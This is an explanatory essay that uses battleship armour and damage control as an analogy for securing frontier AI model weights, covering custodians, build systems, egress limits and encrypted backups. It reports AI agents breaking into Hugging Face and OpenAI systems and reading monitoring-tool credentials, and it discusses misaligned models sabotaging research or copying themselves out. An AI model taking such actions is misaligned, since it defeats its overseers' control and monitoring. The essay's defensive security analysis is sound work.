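A company can resume training from a checkpoint, whereas a spare magazine can't save a ship once the first one explodes. If the company saves a checkpoint every three hours, a sudden stop loses an hour and a half of work on average, or about 22,500 chip-hours in the example.

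A checkpoint has to survive whatever stopped the training run. After the drone strikes in the Gulf, most of Amazon's customers recovered from backups or data in other regions. In September the company said it couldn't restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites. An AI company therefore needs to keep at least one checkpoint in another building, though it could be stolen from there too.

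Suppose each building has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing its copy to a disaster, and a separate 2 per cent chance of losing it to a thief. With three copies in three buildings, the chance that disasters destroy all of them is 0.02³, or less than one in 100,000. The chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − 0.98³, or nearly 6 per cent. This assumes the events are independent, which they would not be in a war.

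The company can reduce the risk by encrypting the spare copy and keeping the key elsewhere. A vault that holds only encrypted drives needs no researchers, cooling plant or outside connection, so it is much easier to guard than a cluster. But a checkpoint can't replace the chips, so Yandex would still have had to find new A100s even if it had saved every file.

A recent checkpoint also won't undo damage that began before it was saved. If engineers discover in week 12 that someone altered the training code in week 3, they have to go back nine weeks. If an attacker scattered poisoned examples through the data from the start, every checkpoint may contain some of their effect. Keeping a few early checkpoints lets the engineers repeat a stretch of training on other machines and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. A small difference may come from normal variation between chips, but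 a large one would be a reason to stop the run.

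## What the unprotected parts must still do

A navy can lose a battleship even if no shell enters its citadel. The unarmoured ends help keep the ship afloat, the rudder steers it, and the radar and command posts let its officers find the enemy. Designers could heavily armour very few of these parts. An AI company's protected core similarly depends on login systems, build machines, monitoring and staff, most of which usually sit outside the barrier.

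### A citadel that has to float

Naval Gazing defines reserve buoyancy as the volume of hull between the waterline and the height at which water would start to come in if the ship sank lower. Reserve buoyancy is one reason the citadel's length matters.

Take a box-shaped ship 600 feet long and 100 feet wide that floats 30 feet deep. To stay afloat it has to push aside

600 × 100 × 30 = 1.8 million cubic feet of water.

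The ship's watertight sides rise another 10 feet above the waterline, which gives it 600,000 cubic feet of reserve buoyancy. If shells riddle both unarmoured ends and they flood, they provide no buoyancy, and the citadel alone must displace the full 1.8 million cubic feet of water. A citadel *L* feet long then floats at a depth of 18,000 ÷ *L* feet.

| Length of citadel | Depth with both ends flooded | Result |
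|---|---|---|
| 480 ft | 37.5 ft | Floats with 2.5 ft to spare |
| 450 ft | 40 ft | On the point of sinking |
| 400 ft | 45 ft | Sinks |

The 400-foot citadel sinks even though nothing has pierced it. American designers used the term "raft body" for a citadel big enough to float the whole ship, and NavWeaps notes that designers in other countries sometimes missed this requirement. A real hull tapers towards the bow and stern, so its ends hold less volume than their length suggests. Its citadel can therefore be somewhat shorter than the box's.

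Flooding one end can be worse than flooding both. If only the 60-foot bow of the first ship fills, the front loses lift but not weight, so the ship tips forward. The front of the citadel ends up about 44 feet deep, which puts its top 4 feet below the surface. The crew could level the ship by flooding the stern as well, which uses up more of the reserve but leaves the ship floating at 37.5 feet.

### Reed, Barnaby and the *Inflexible*

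In 1877 Edward Reed, who had run British warship design until 1870 and then entered Parliament, argued in *The Times* that gunfire could capsize *Inflexible* by flooding its ends, without hitting the citadel. He thought the ship was more likely to roll over than to sink upright. When a ship leans, more of the hull on its lower side goes underwater, and the added lift there turns the ship back. An end riddled with holes gives no such lift, because the water inside rises and falls with the sea outside. *Inflexible*'s citadel covered only about a third of the hull, so in a box-shaped ship of the same proportions, flooding the ends would remove about two thirds of this righting effect.

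Nathaniel Barnaby, Reed's brother-in-law and successor, defended the design. He argued that the cork, coal and stores in the ends would keep much of the water out even after shells had torn the plating open. The box ship suggests that this could keep a damaged ship afloat. If cork fills half the space in the ends of the ship with the 400-foot citadel, the hull floats at a depth of 36 feet, as though 500 feet of its length were sound.

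The Admiralty appointed a committee under Admiral Sir James Hope, whose members included William Froude, a pioneer of testing ship models in water tanks. The committee thought it very unlikely that an enemy would both riddle the ends completely and blow out all the cork and stores. It found that the ship would keep a little stability even then. It judged the design a fair balance, and the navy finished the ship.

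Reed had described what would happen if the ends were gone, and much of the committee's answer concerned how likely that was. Such a judgement can go out of date quickly, as this one did when quick-firing guns arrived a few years later. *Inflexible* bombarded the forts at Alexandria in 1882 but never fought another battleship, so no battle settled the argument.

### Three ships with flooded bows

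Flooding at one end could destroy a large modern ship even if no magazine exploded, as happened to the German battlecruiser *Lützow* at Jutland. British shells opened the bow, and water spread aft as the ship steamed for home. By early the next morning it had taken in about 8,000 tons of water, and the bow lay so deep that the propellers were coming out of the sea. The captain evacuated the crew, and a German torpedo boat sank the ship.

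Japan's *Yamato* and *Musashi*, the largest battleships ever built, had very thick citadels and large bows with little armour. Flooding in the bow made such a ship hard to handle long before it was in danger of sinking. Many Japanese ships also had walls running lengthwise through the hull, which kept water on the side where it came in and made the ship lean. American commanders roughly understood this weakness. According to Naval Gazing, *Musashi* took 19 torpedoes and 7 bombs, with hits on both sides, before it sank in 1944. Six months later the Americans told pilots to attack *Yamato* only on the port side, and 11 torpedoes and 6 bombs were enough to sink it. The two attacks differed in other ways, so the difference of eight torpedoes is only a rough measure of how much the lean mattered.

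Water also gets past undamaged walls because crews leave doors open, dirt damages the seals, and ventilation ducts join compartments that ought to be separate. The navy converted the third ship of the class, *Shinano*, into an aircraft carrier, which sank on its first voyage after a submarine attack. Naval Gazing attributes the loss to poor watertightness and an untrained crew.

### Losing the rudder and the radar

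On 26 May 1941 a torpedo from a British aircraft jammed *Bismarck*'s rudders. The engines still turned and the magazines were safe, but the crew could no longer hold a course away from the enemy, and British battleships caught up the next morning. *Hiei*, which lost its steering off Guadalcanal, couldn't get away either. Designers could armour the steering motor, as they did in *Nevada*, but they couldn't enclose the rudder because it has to swing freely in the water.

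*South Dakota*'s electrical power failed before the Japanese opened fire, and according to NavWeaps, a badly judged turn then showed the ship's outline to the enemy. Shells wrecked nearly all the radar, leaving the officers with very little idea of what was around them, and the ship withdrew. It never lost its steering or came near sinking. The naval historians William Garzke and Robert Dulin, whom NavWeaps quotes, concluded that the hits had not materially affected its buoyancy, stability or hull strength.

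These losses need different remedies, since spare buoyancy can't turn a rudder and a second rudder can't find an enemy in the dark. They also have different counterparts in an AI company:

| What the ship loses | Ships | What an AI company could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Buoyancy | *Lützow*, *Musashi*, *Yamato* | The staff, parts, data and code that keep the core working |
| Steering | *Bismarck*, *Hiei* | Control over logins, software builds and administrators' machines |
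| Sight and command | *South Dakota* | Monitoring, and reliable contact between the people in charge |

The analogy is weakest for steering. The pilot who jammed *Bismarck*'s rudders couldn't steer the ship into a British port, but an intruder who takes over a login system may be able to send commands to the core.

### Which outside systems can command the core?

A company's login system, often called its identity system, confirms who each person is and what they may do. Suppose two custodians must approve any copying of the weights, and the enclave identifies them through the same login system as everyone else. An intruder who controls that system can reset both custodians' passwords, register new phones for both and give both approvals himself. The two-person rule therefore protects the weights only if the login system is secure.

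The enclave therefore needs its own short list of custodians, each with a hardware key that they register in person inside the building. The company's ordinary login system could be allowed to suspend a custodian, for instance when someone leaves, but never to add one. Suspension also needs a limit, because an intruder who controlled the login system could otherwise lock everybody out. Any suspension that would leave fewer than four active custodians might require one of them to confirm it in person.

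Build machines turn engineers' code into programs that computers can run. The enclave accepts only signed programs, but a signature doesn't help if an intruder alters the program between the engineers' review and the signing. In 2020, attackers planted code in the build process of the American software firm SolarWinds, which signed the result and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers. An AI company could build each program on two separate machines and sign it only if the two copies match exactly. The final comparison and the signing key belong inside the core. The engineers' editing tools can stay outside, because a bad change made there still has to get past the reviewers.

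An intruder who controls an administrator's laptop can wait until the administrator has logged in, then send commands in the administrator's name. Extra proof of identity at login doesn't help, because the administrator has already supplied it. Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by allowing staff to reach the protected network only from machines inside the hardened rooms.

Monitoring software should be able to observe the core without controlling it. Many commercial monitoring programs run with full privileges and accept updates from their maker, so whoever sends the updates can change the machine. In July 2024 a faulty update to a security program from the American company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, though no one had attacked them. In an enclave, the monitor could receive its records over a one-way link. The records would count towards the cap on outgoing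 data, but a 200-byte alarm would use little of it. A hundred alarms a second would fill a cap of 20 kilobytes a second.

Staff are the hardest to place inside or outside the citadel, because custodians can command the core by design but spend most of their lives outside it. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest substitute for government clearance that a private company can feasibly run, but they list as an open question whether it is good enough without the government's help. Their group also wants companies to be able to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to, which would leave little time to find and vet custodians from scratch.

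Systems for pay, sales and public relations shouldn't be able to command the core, but they may do so indirectly. In many companies, a new entry in the personnel database automatically creates a login account, so someone who can edit personnel records can get a login by inventing an employee. Engineers have to trace such chains back to their source, as the navy's engineers did when they followed the rudder's power cable to the generator.

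### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents were working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). They got in through ordinary third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral's draft report says they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about advanced models.

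Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring detected "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the outside products. Those failed attempts make the 12 hours less impressive, but the agents still found a way in.

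Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the reported breach meant and how Cathedral behaved, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Cathedral argued that weak business software was enough to endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the threat to national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post* and thought the problem was significant. He said that every company struggles with outside software but that Anthropic could have done better.

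Both sides had reasons to tell the story their way. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Anthropic sells a product that depends on customers' trust. All three news accounts draw on the same newspaper report, so they aren't independent evidence.

The intrusion is fairly good evidence that a capable attacker could get into the company's business systems, but poor evidence about how well the core is protected. The weights may have stayed safe because a barrier stopped the agents, because the agents never tried to reach them, or because Cathedral told them to stop. Nobody has published which IT systems the agents entered. Access to a list of laptops would matter little, but a system that resets passwords might have been one the core depends on, as a warship depends on its rudder. The accounts describe agents reading data but don't mention any changing it, which an intruder would need to do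 to create a record for a fake employee.

Information alone can still help the next intruder. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a group that used a restricted Anthropic model after guessing its online location. The group had learned from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, how Anthropic named its earlier models. Using a model is much less serious than obtaining its weights, but knowing a naming pattern should never have helped the group so much. If a core is safe only while outsiders don't know its layout, it will become unsafe when someone reads the company's messages.

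### The device in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in a conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. The criminal complaint alleges that cameras recorded an OpenAI engineer near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorised to use it (Associated Press, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, ABC News, 2026). The company then put a camera in the room, and according to the FBI, it recorded him coming in and checking behind the television. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

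CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors later alleged contacts with the Saudi royal family and said a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and infant son. The defence lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The defence also said that the official was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left because of her visa. On 6 November the engineer pleaded not guilty to the single charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*).

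OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. As with Anthropic, this is the company's own statement, made while the investigation was still going on. The complaint does not say what he meant to do with any recordings.

Even a conviction would not show how strong OpenAI's core is, because the charge concerns conversations in a room. Those conversations can give away research methods, which no enclave contains. They can also reveal who the custodians are, when an engineer plans to move a copy of the weights, or which security exception is still open. An insider with a building pass can learn all this without touching a protected computer. The company found the device quickly, about two days after prosecutors say he planted it. But the room had no camera until then, and a more careful spy might have chosen a room that nobody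 searched.

### How much could a company lose?

The core's safety depends on which machines an intruder controls, not how many. An intruder might control nine tenths of a company's computers, including everything in sales, personnel and the public website, and the core could still run safely if none of them could send it commands. But control of the one machine that signs the core's code would be enough to make it unsafe.

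A company needs some spare custodians for the same reason that a ship needs spare volume, but each one gives an enemy another way in. Suppose any two of 12 custodians can approve a copy of the weights, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of coming under an enemy's control during a year. The chance that at least two do is about 5 per cent. With 30 custodians it is about 23 per cent. But if there are only three, and each is away a tenth of the time, the company can't find two of them on about ten days a year.

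A core cut off from the rest of the company becomes unsafe before it becomes useless. With 300 spare chips in the building and five failing each day, training can continue for 60 days without a delivery, provided the data and signed code are already inside. Losing the link to customers may matter less than it used to. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of the most advanced models' value to come from research inside the company, although even that stops if the researchers can't get results out.

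Losing the monitoring is more urgent. The draft standard counts a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. Engineers who can't see what such a model is doing shouldn't let it keep working just because the core's defences are intact. But if the core always shuts down when monitoring fails, an attacker could stop a training run by cutting one cable. A second, separate monitoring line would help. If both lines fail, the core could finish the calculation in progress, save a checkpoint and wait.

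The response to an intrusion can also cause damage. In 1942 firefighters in New York pumped so much water into the burning liner *Normandie* that it capsized at the pier. A company that cancels every password and key after a breach may lock out everyone who could check the core. It should decide beforehand which few people and machines will keep their access after such a reset, and practise working with only those.

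If engineers can't tell whether the intruder reached the signing key or the list of custodians, they should stop the core until they can. A cluster of 15,000 chips loses 360,000 chip-hours for each day it is stopped, so a company racing its competitors will want to restart early. The custodians, who don't have to meet the research deadline, would be better placed to decide when to restart than the people running the training.

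## Where the comparison breaks for networked software

Shellfire leaves holes that a ship's crew can count, and the enemy uses up a shell for each one. An intruder can copy a file without leaving any such damage, and can reuse a method that worked on one machine against others with almost no extra effort. Unlike a ship's ammunition, which does nothing by itself, a model can also write and run programs.

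### One theft is enough

*South Dakota* took 26 or 27 hits off Guadalcanal and still got home for repairs. Each hit did limited damage that the crew could see. A company that stops 26 attempts to copy its model's weights but misses the 27th permanently loses the secrecy of those weights. It may not notice the theft until a rival offers a suspiciously similar model, and even then the rival might have distilled the model from its outputs instead of stealing the weights.

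Every extra place that holds the weights therefore adds risk. Suppose a company keeps them at *n* sites, and each site has an independent chance *p* of a successful theft during the year. The chance that every site stays secure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a company keeps copies of its weights at ten sites, each with a 2 per cent chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18 per cent in one year and 64 per cent over five. A navy with ten battleships, each with a 2 per cent chance of sinking in a year, has the same 18 per cent chance of losing at least one. But the navy would normally have nine ships left, whereas the company can't make its weights secret again by protecting the other nine copies.

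To bring the total for ten sites down to 2 per cent, the company would have to make each site about ten times safer. It may do better to look for the worst site. If nine sites each have a 0.5 per cent chance of theft and the tenth, perhaps a test laboratory, has a 10 per cent chance, the total is about 14 per cent. Making the other nine perfectly secure would reduce the total only to 10 per cent, while removing the weights from the laboratory would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

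The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows several Weight Enclaves in different buildings, but this arithmetic is a reason to use few. A cloud provider that runs the model for customers and a vault with a forgotten backup both count as sites. Nobody can measure *p* for an attack by a state, so the formula is better for comparing arrangements than for predicting thefts.

It also assumes that the sites fail independently. If all ten run the same software and one flaw in it is the only way in, the thief can enter either all of them or none, and the total chance falls back to 2 per cent. However, a saboteur who found the flaw could stop all ten sites at once. A flaw that opens ten sites is also more valuable than a flaw that opens one, so attackers will work harder to find it.

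### The same hole in every copy

Armoured ships could share a weakness, but each ship had to be attacked separately. American pilots exploited a weakness in *Yamato* that they knew from *Musashi*, and they still needed 17 more hits and lost ten aircraft. An exploit, the program that takes advantage of a software flaw, is a file, so once someone has written it, using it on a thousand identical machines takes little more work than using it on one.

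In April 2014, engineers announced a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used to encrypt their connections. An attacker could make a server send back more of its memory than it should, which could include passwords or private keys. The flaw had been in the library for two years, and most servers kept no record that would show whether anyone had exploited it.

Thiergart and colleagues partly address this problem by pairing encryption devices from different makers on the links between sites, a practice that the NSA calls the "Rule of Two". The second device encrypts what the first has encrypted, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. Cryptographers point out that attackers rarely break a modern cipher and more often exploit a mistake in the product that runs it, which is a good reason to use different manufacturers and not just different ciphers.

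Using two different products helps only when the attacker has to get through both. Suppose he has a 10 per cent chance of having a working attack on any given product, and these chances are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that he gets the data |
|---|---|
| Two devices in series, same make | 10% |
| Two devices in series, different makes | 1% |
| Two sites with one device each, same make | 10% |
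| Two sites with one device each, different makes | 19% |

In the last arrangement, using different equipment at each site makes theft easier, because the attacker needs to break into only one site and can choose the one he knows how to open. A company worried about sabotage might still want different equipment, so that one flaw can't stop both sites.

Products from two brands may also contain the same part. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak encryption keys. An attacker could work out the private key from the public one, which owners normally share freely. Several brands' smart cards, login tokens and computer security chips used the library. The researchers estimated that it was in about a quarter of all computer security chips. Some of the affected products had passed official security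 certification.

If 2 of the 10 percentage points in the example come from a part that both makes share, the chance of defeating both rises from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. Adding a third and fourth make that also contain it can't bring the chance below 2 per cent. A buyer therefore has to ask what is inside each device and who wrote its software. Using different makes also achieves little if one administrator sets up both devices from the same laptop.

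The second device also has drawbacks. According to the federal controls that the draft builds on, variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. If each device is out of order 1 per cent of the time and blocks all traffic when it fails, two in series will block the link about 2 per cent of the time. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such devices among their open questions.

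The draft requires this variety only for the encryption devices. Extending it to AI chips would be hard, because a chip must hold its part of the weights unencrypted while it calculates, and a second chip can't protect them during that time. The company can instead rely on the egress limit, which still holds if a flaw compromises every chip in the building, provided that the device enforcing the limit doesn't share the chips' software, keys or administrators.

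### Armour that needs updates

A warship's armour belt stayed much the same for years after the shipyard fitted it. Navies sometimes added steel later, as the British did to *Lion*, but that took a dockyard, and an enemy could not tamper with the plates from a distance. Firmware needs repairs throughout its life because people keep finding flaws in it. The researchers who discovered the Infineon flaw reported it in February 2017 and kept it from the public until October. It affected more than 750,000 identity cards in Estonia, where people use them to sign documents online.

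The updates that repair a chip's firmware change the most sensitive part of the machine. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the firmware can switch off the chip's other protections. Checking each update's signature keeps out most intruders, but it makes the company depend on a key that someone else guards.

Old firmware is another problem, because its signature stays valid. An attacker who can't forge an update might reinstall an older version with a publicly known flaw. A chip can prevent this with a version counter that only goes up. But if a new version is faulty, engineers can't return to the previous one and have to wait for the manufacturer to issue another.

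Companies also have to decide how quickly to install an update. Waiting is dangerous for a server on the internet, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw it repairs. Suppose that flaw gives attackers a 1 per cent chance of getting in each month, the update has a 0.5 per cent chance of being malicious, and a month of testing would catch half of malicious updates. Waiting a month then adds 1 percentage point of risk and removes only 0.25, so the company should install the update at once.

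The answer can change for an enclave with no outside connection, where the same flaw might give an attacker only a 0.1 per cent chance each month. Waiting a month then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk and removes 0.25. The company could use that month to try the update on a few machines that hold no weights. It could also require two custodians to approve the update before anyone carries it inside, so that stealing the manufacturer's key wouldn't be enough to get a malicious update installed.

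At least one part of the core, the egress limit, can stay almost as fixed as steel. Engineers could set it with a transmitter that physically can't send faster than the limit and has no way to accept new firmware. Custodians would have to physically replace the transmitter to change the limit or correct a fault, which is practical for a few outgoing lines but wouldn't be for 15,000 chips.

### Contents that can act

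The cordite in a warship's citadel can't open a hatch, but a frontier model can write programs, and a company that uses it for research gives it accounts and permissions to run them. The barrier therefore has to contain the model as well as keep intruders out.

Models have already broken into real computers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing got into production servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and into OpenAI's own systems, where they read stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. These incidents show that a company has to account for the possibility that the model it is protecting will itself attack computer systems. They don't show that a model could escape from a Weight Enclave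 of the kind in the draft, because none of them involved one.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, compares such models with human staff. The American government defines insider risk as harm that someone does through authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly". By that definition, a model can be an insider risk without intending harm. Apollo Research finds that insider-risk policies haven't adapted to AI, and recommends evaluating models before and during use and monitoring what they do.

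The comparison with staff is useful but incomplete. A company can't interview a model's former colleagues, but it can run thousands of tests on the model that no employee would tolerate. An enemy who wants to recruit twelve custodians also has to persuade each one separately, whereas ten thousand copies of a model have the same weights, so a fault in one is probably in all of them.

Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to help a good deal against misaligned models too. However, their first version, of March 2026, leaves measures specifically for such models to later revisions.

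Shielded racks are one example of the overlap. The draft requires them around machines in the enclave that process protected models, because spies can learn from a computer's radio emissions and an advanced model might be able to use those emissions to communicate. The specification calls for 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

An egress limit works whether a person or a model is trying to send the weights out, but it does much less to stop harmful messages. At 20 kilobytes a second, a 100-byte instruction leaves the enclave in 5 milliseconds, and researchers may act on it because they expect useful advice from the model. So someone outside the enclave has to check what the model proposes before another system carries it out.

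The company also has to restrict the model's permissions. No account the model can use should be able to raise the egress limit, sign code or access the monitoring system's credentials. This is harder when the model helps build the defences, and in the draft, models are expected to do important security work. Formal verification can help, because a separate program checks the proof regardless of who wrote the code.

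The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a system for managing AI agents' permissions third in importance among security projects, and the study of "self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the computers that host it, fifth for value for money. Both projects still have to be done, so a company that builds an enclave now will have to develop many of its inward-facing rules itself.

### Weapons that got past the citadel

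*Nevada*'s designers planned its armour to stop shells, and other weapons soon got past it. Torpedoes struck below the armour belt, where the citadel had no armoured floor. The bomb thought to have set off *Arizona*'s magazines at Pearl Harbor was a converted 16-inch shell. A Japanese aircraft dropped it from about 10,000 feet, so it fell far more steeply than a shell fired at normal battle range. *Arizona*'s designers worked before the First World War, when no aircraft could have carried such a weapon into battle.

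The German battleship *Tirpitz* shows how quickly protection could become inadequate. In April 1944, British carrier aircraft badly damaged its upper works but did little harm to the spaces under the armour. In November, heavy bombers attacked it with Tallboy bombs weighing about 12,000 pounds each. One landed amidships, blew a very large hole in the side and bottom, and destroyed the section of belt armour beside it, and the ship soon capsized.

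Guidance made bombs and missiles more likely to hit. In September 1943, a German guided bomb set off a magazine in the Italian battleship *Roma*, which had entered service 15 months earlier, and more than 1,200 men died. After the war, missiles let small boats and aircraft hit a ship from beyond the range of its guns, and an immune zone calculated for shells did not protect against them.

Navies stopped building battleships. They relied more on radar, fighters and anti-aircraft weapons to destroy an attacker before it could strike, and they spread their striking power over more ships. But many modern warships still have light armour around magazines and control rooms.

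An AI company faces a similar mismatch in timing. Thiergart and colleagues point out that hardware protections take years to develop and that engineers must design them into a chip before its plans go to the factory. If development takes three years and the company uses the chip for four, the protections must withstand attacks invented up to seven years after design began, but AI systems can find possible new software flaws within weeks.

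Battleship designers gave up on protecting the core partly because stopping heavier bombs would have taken more steel than a ship could carry. Their decision does not necessarily carry over to software, because some digital protections can be made much stronger with few extra resources. Lengthening an encryption key from 128 to 256 bits adds only 16 bytes but multiplies the number of possible keys by about 3.4 × 10³⁸. This advantage is limited, because most attackers look for a bug or an employee who will help them rather than try to guess the key.

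A core also makes interception more effective. A company needs time between the first alarm and the end of the theft, just as a fleet needs time between the radar warning and the attack. A strict egress limit can extend that time to months, from perhaps a few hours on an unrestricted connection. Companies can also warn each other, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance.

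Dispersal needs more care, because spreading full copies of the weights over many sites gives a thief more chances. A company can disperse a backup safely by encrypting it and splitting the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. Each of three vaults then holds the encrypted file and one share. If each vault independently has a 2 per cent chance of theft during the year, the chance that a thief gets two shares is

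3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = about 0.12 per cent.

That compares with nearly 6 per cent for three unencrypted copies. But splitting the key makes the company more likely to lose the backup, since it can't open it if disasters destroy two of the vaults. If each vault has a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the risk of losing the backup is also about 0.12 per cent. Splitting the key doesn't protect a model in use, because its chips need the decrypted weights.

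The naval precedent therefore supports adding detection and careful dispersal to a company's protected core more than it supports doing without a core. It also suggests designing the core so that engineers can replace its parts, and reserving enough money to replace them. A company that spent its whole security budget on hardening the core and none on monitoring it would repeat the mistake of a navy that bought armour but no fighter aircraft.

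### What software does better than steel

If a spy had copied the plans of *Nevada*, the navy couldn't have moved the magazines. If a company discovers that a custodian's login key has been stolen, it can revoke the key within minutes, and the thief has to start again. Revoking the key doesn't recover weights the thief has already decrypted, so it is most useful when the company detects the theft early.

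Engineers can also wipe a computer and reload it from a known good copy. Six of the eight American battleships damaged at Pearl Harbor returned to service, but *West Virginia* took more than two and a half years. Engineers can have a cluster ready again in hours, so they can wipe machines on a schedule even when nobody suspects an intruder.

Take a thief who needs 116 days to send out a compressed model through a 20-kilobyte-a-second line. If engineers wipe the enclave every week and he needs two days to get back in, he can send data for only five days out of seven and has to break in 24 times. With an independent 5 per cent chance of detection at each break-in, his chance of finishing is

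0.95²⁴ = about 29 per cent.

If each wipe stops training for three hours, the company loses about 2 per cent of its computing time. An intruder who has altered the firmware may keep his access after a wipe, so the machines also have to verify their firmware when they restart.

A proof about a program also applies to every exact copy that runs under the conditions the proof assumes, whereas a firing trial on one armour plate gives only indirect evidence about the next. Easy copying can spread a flaw, but it also helps to spread the repair. After Jutland, dockyard workers had to add steel to British ships one at a time, while an AI company can load a tested correction onto thousands of chips in a night.
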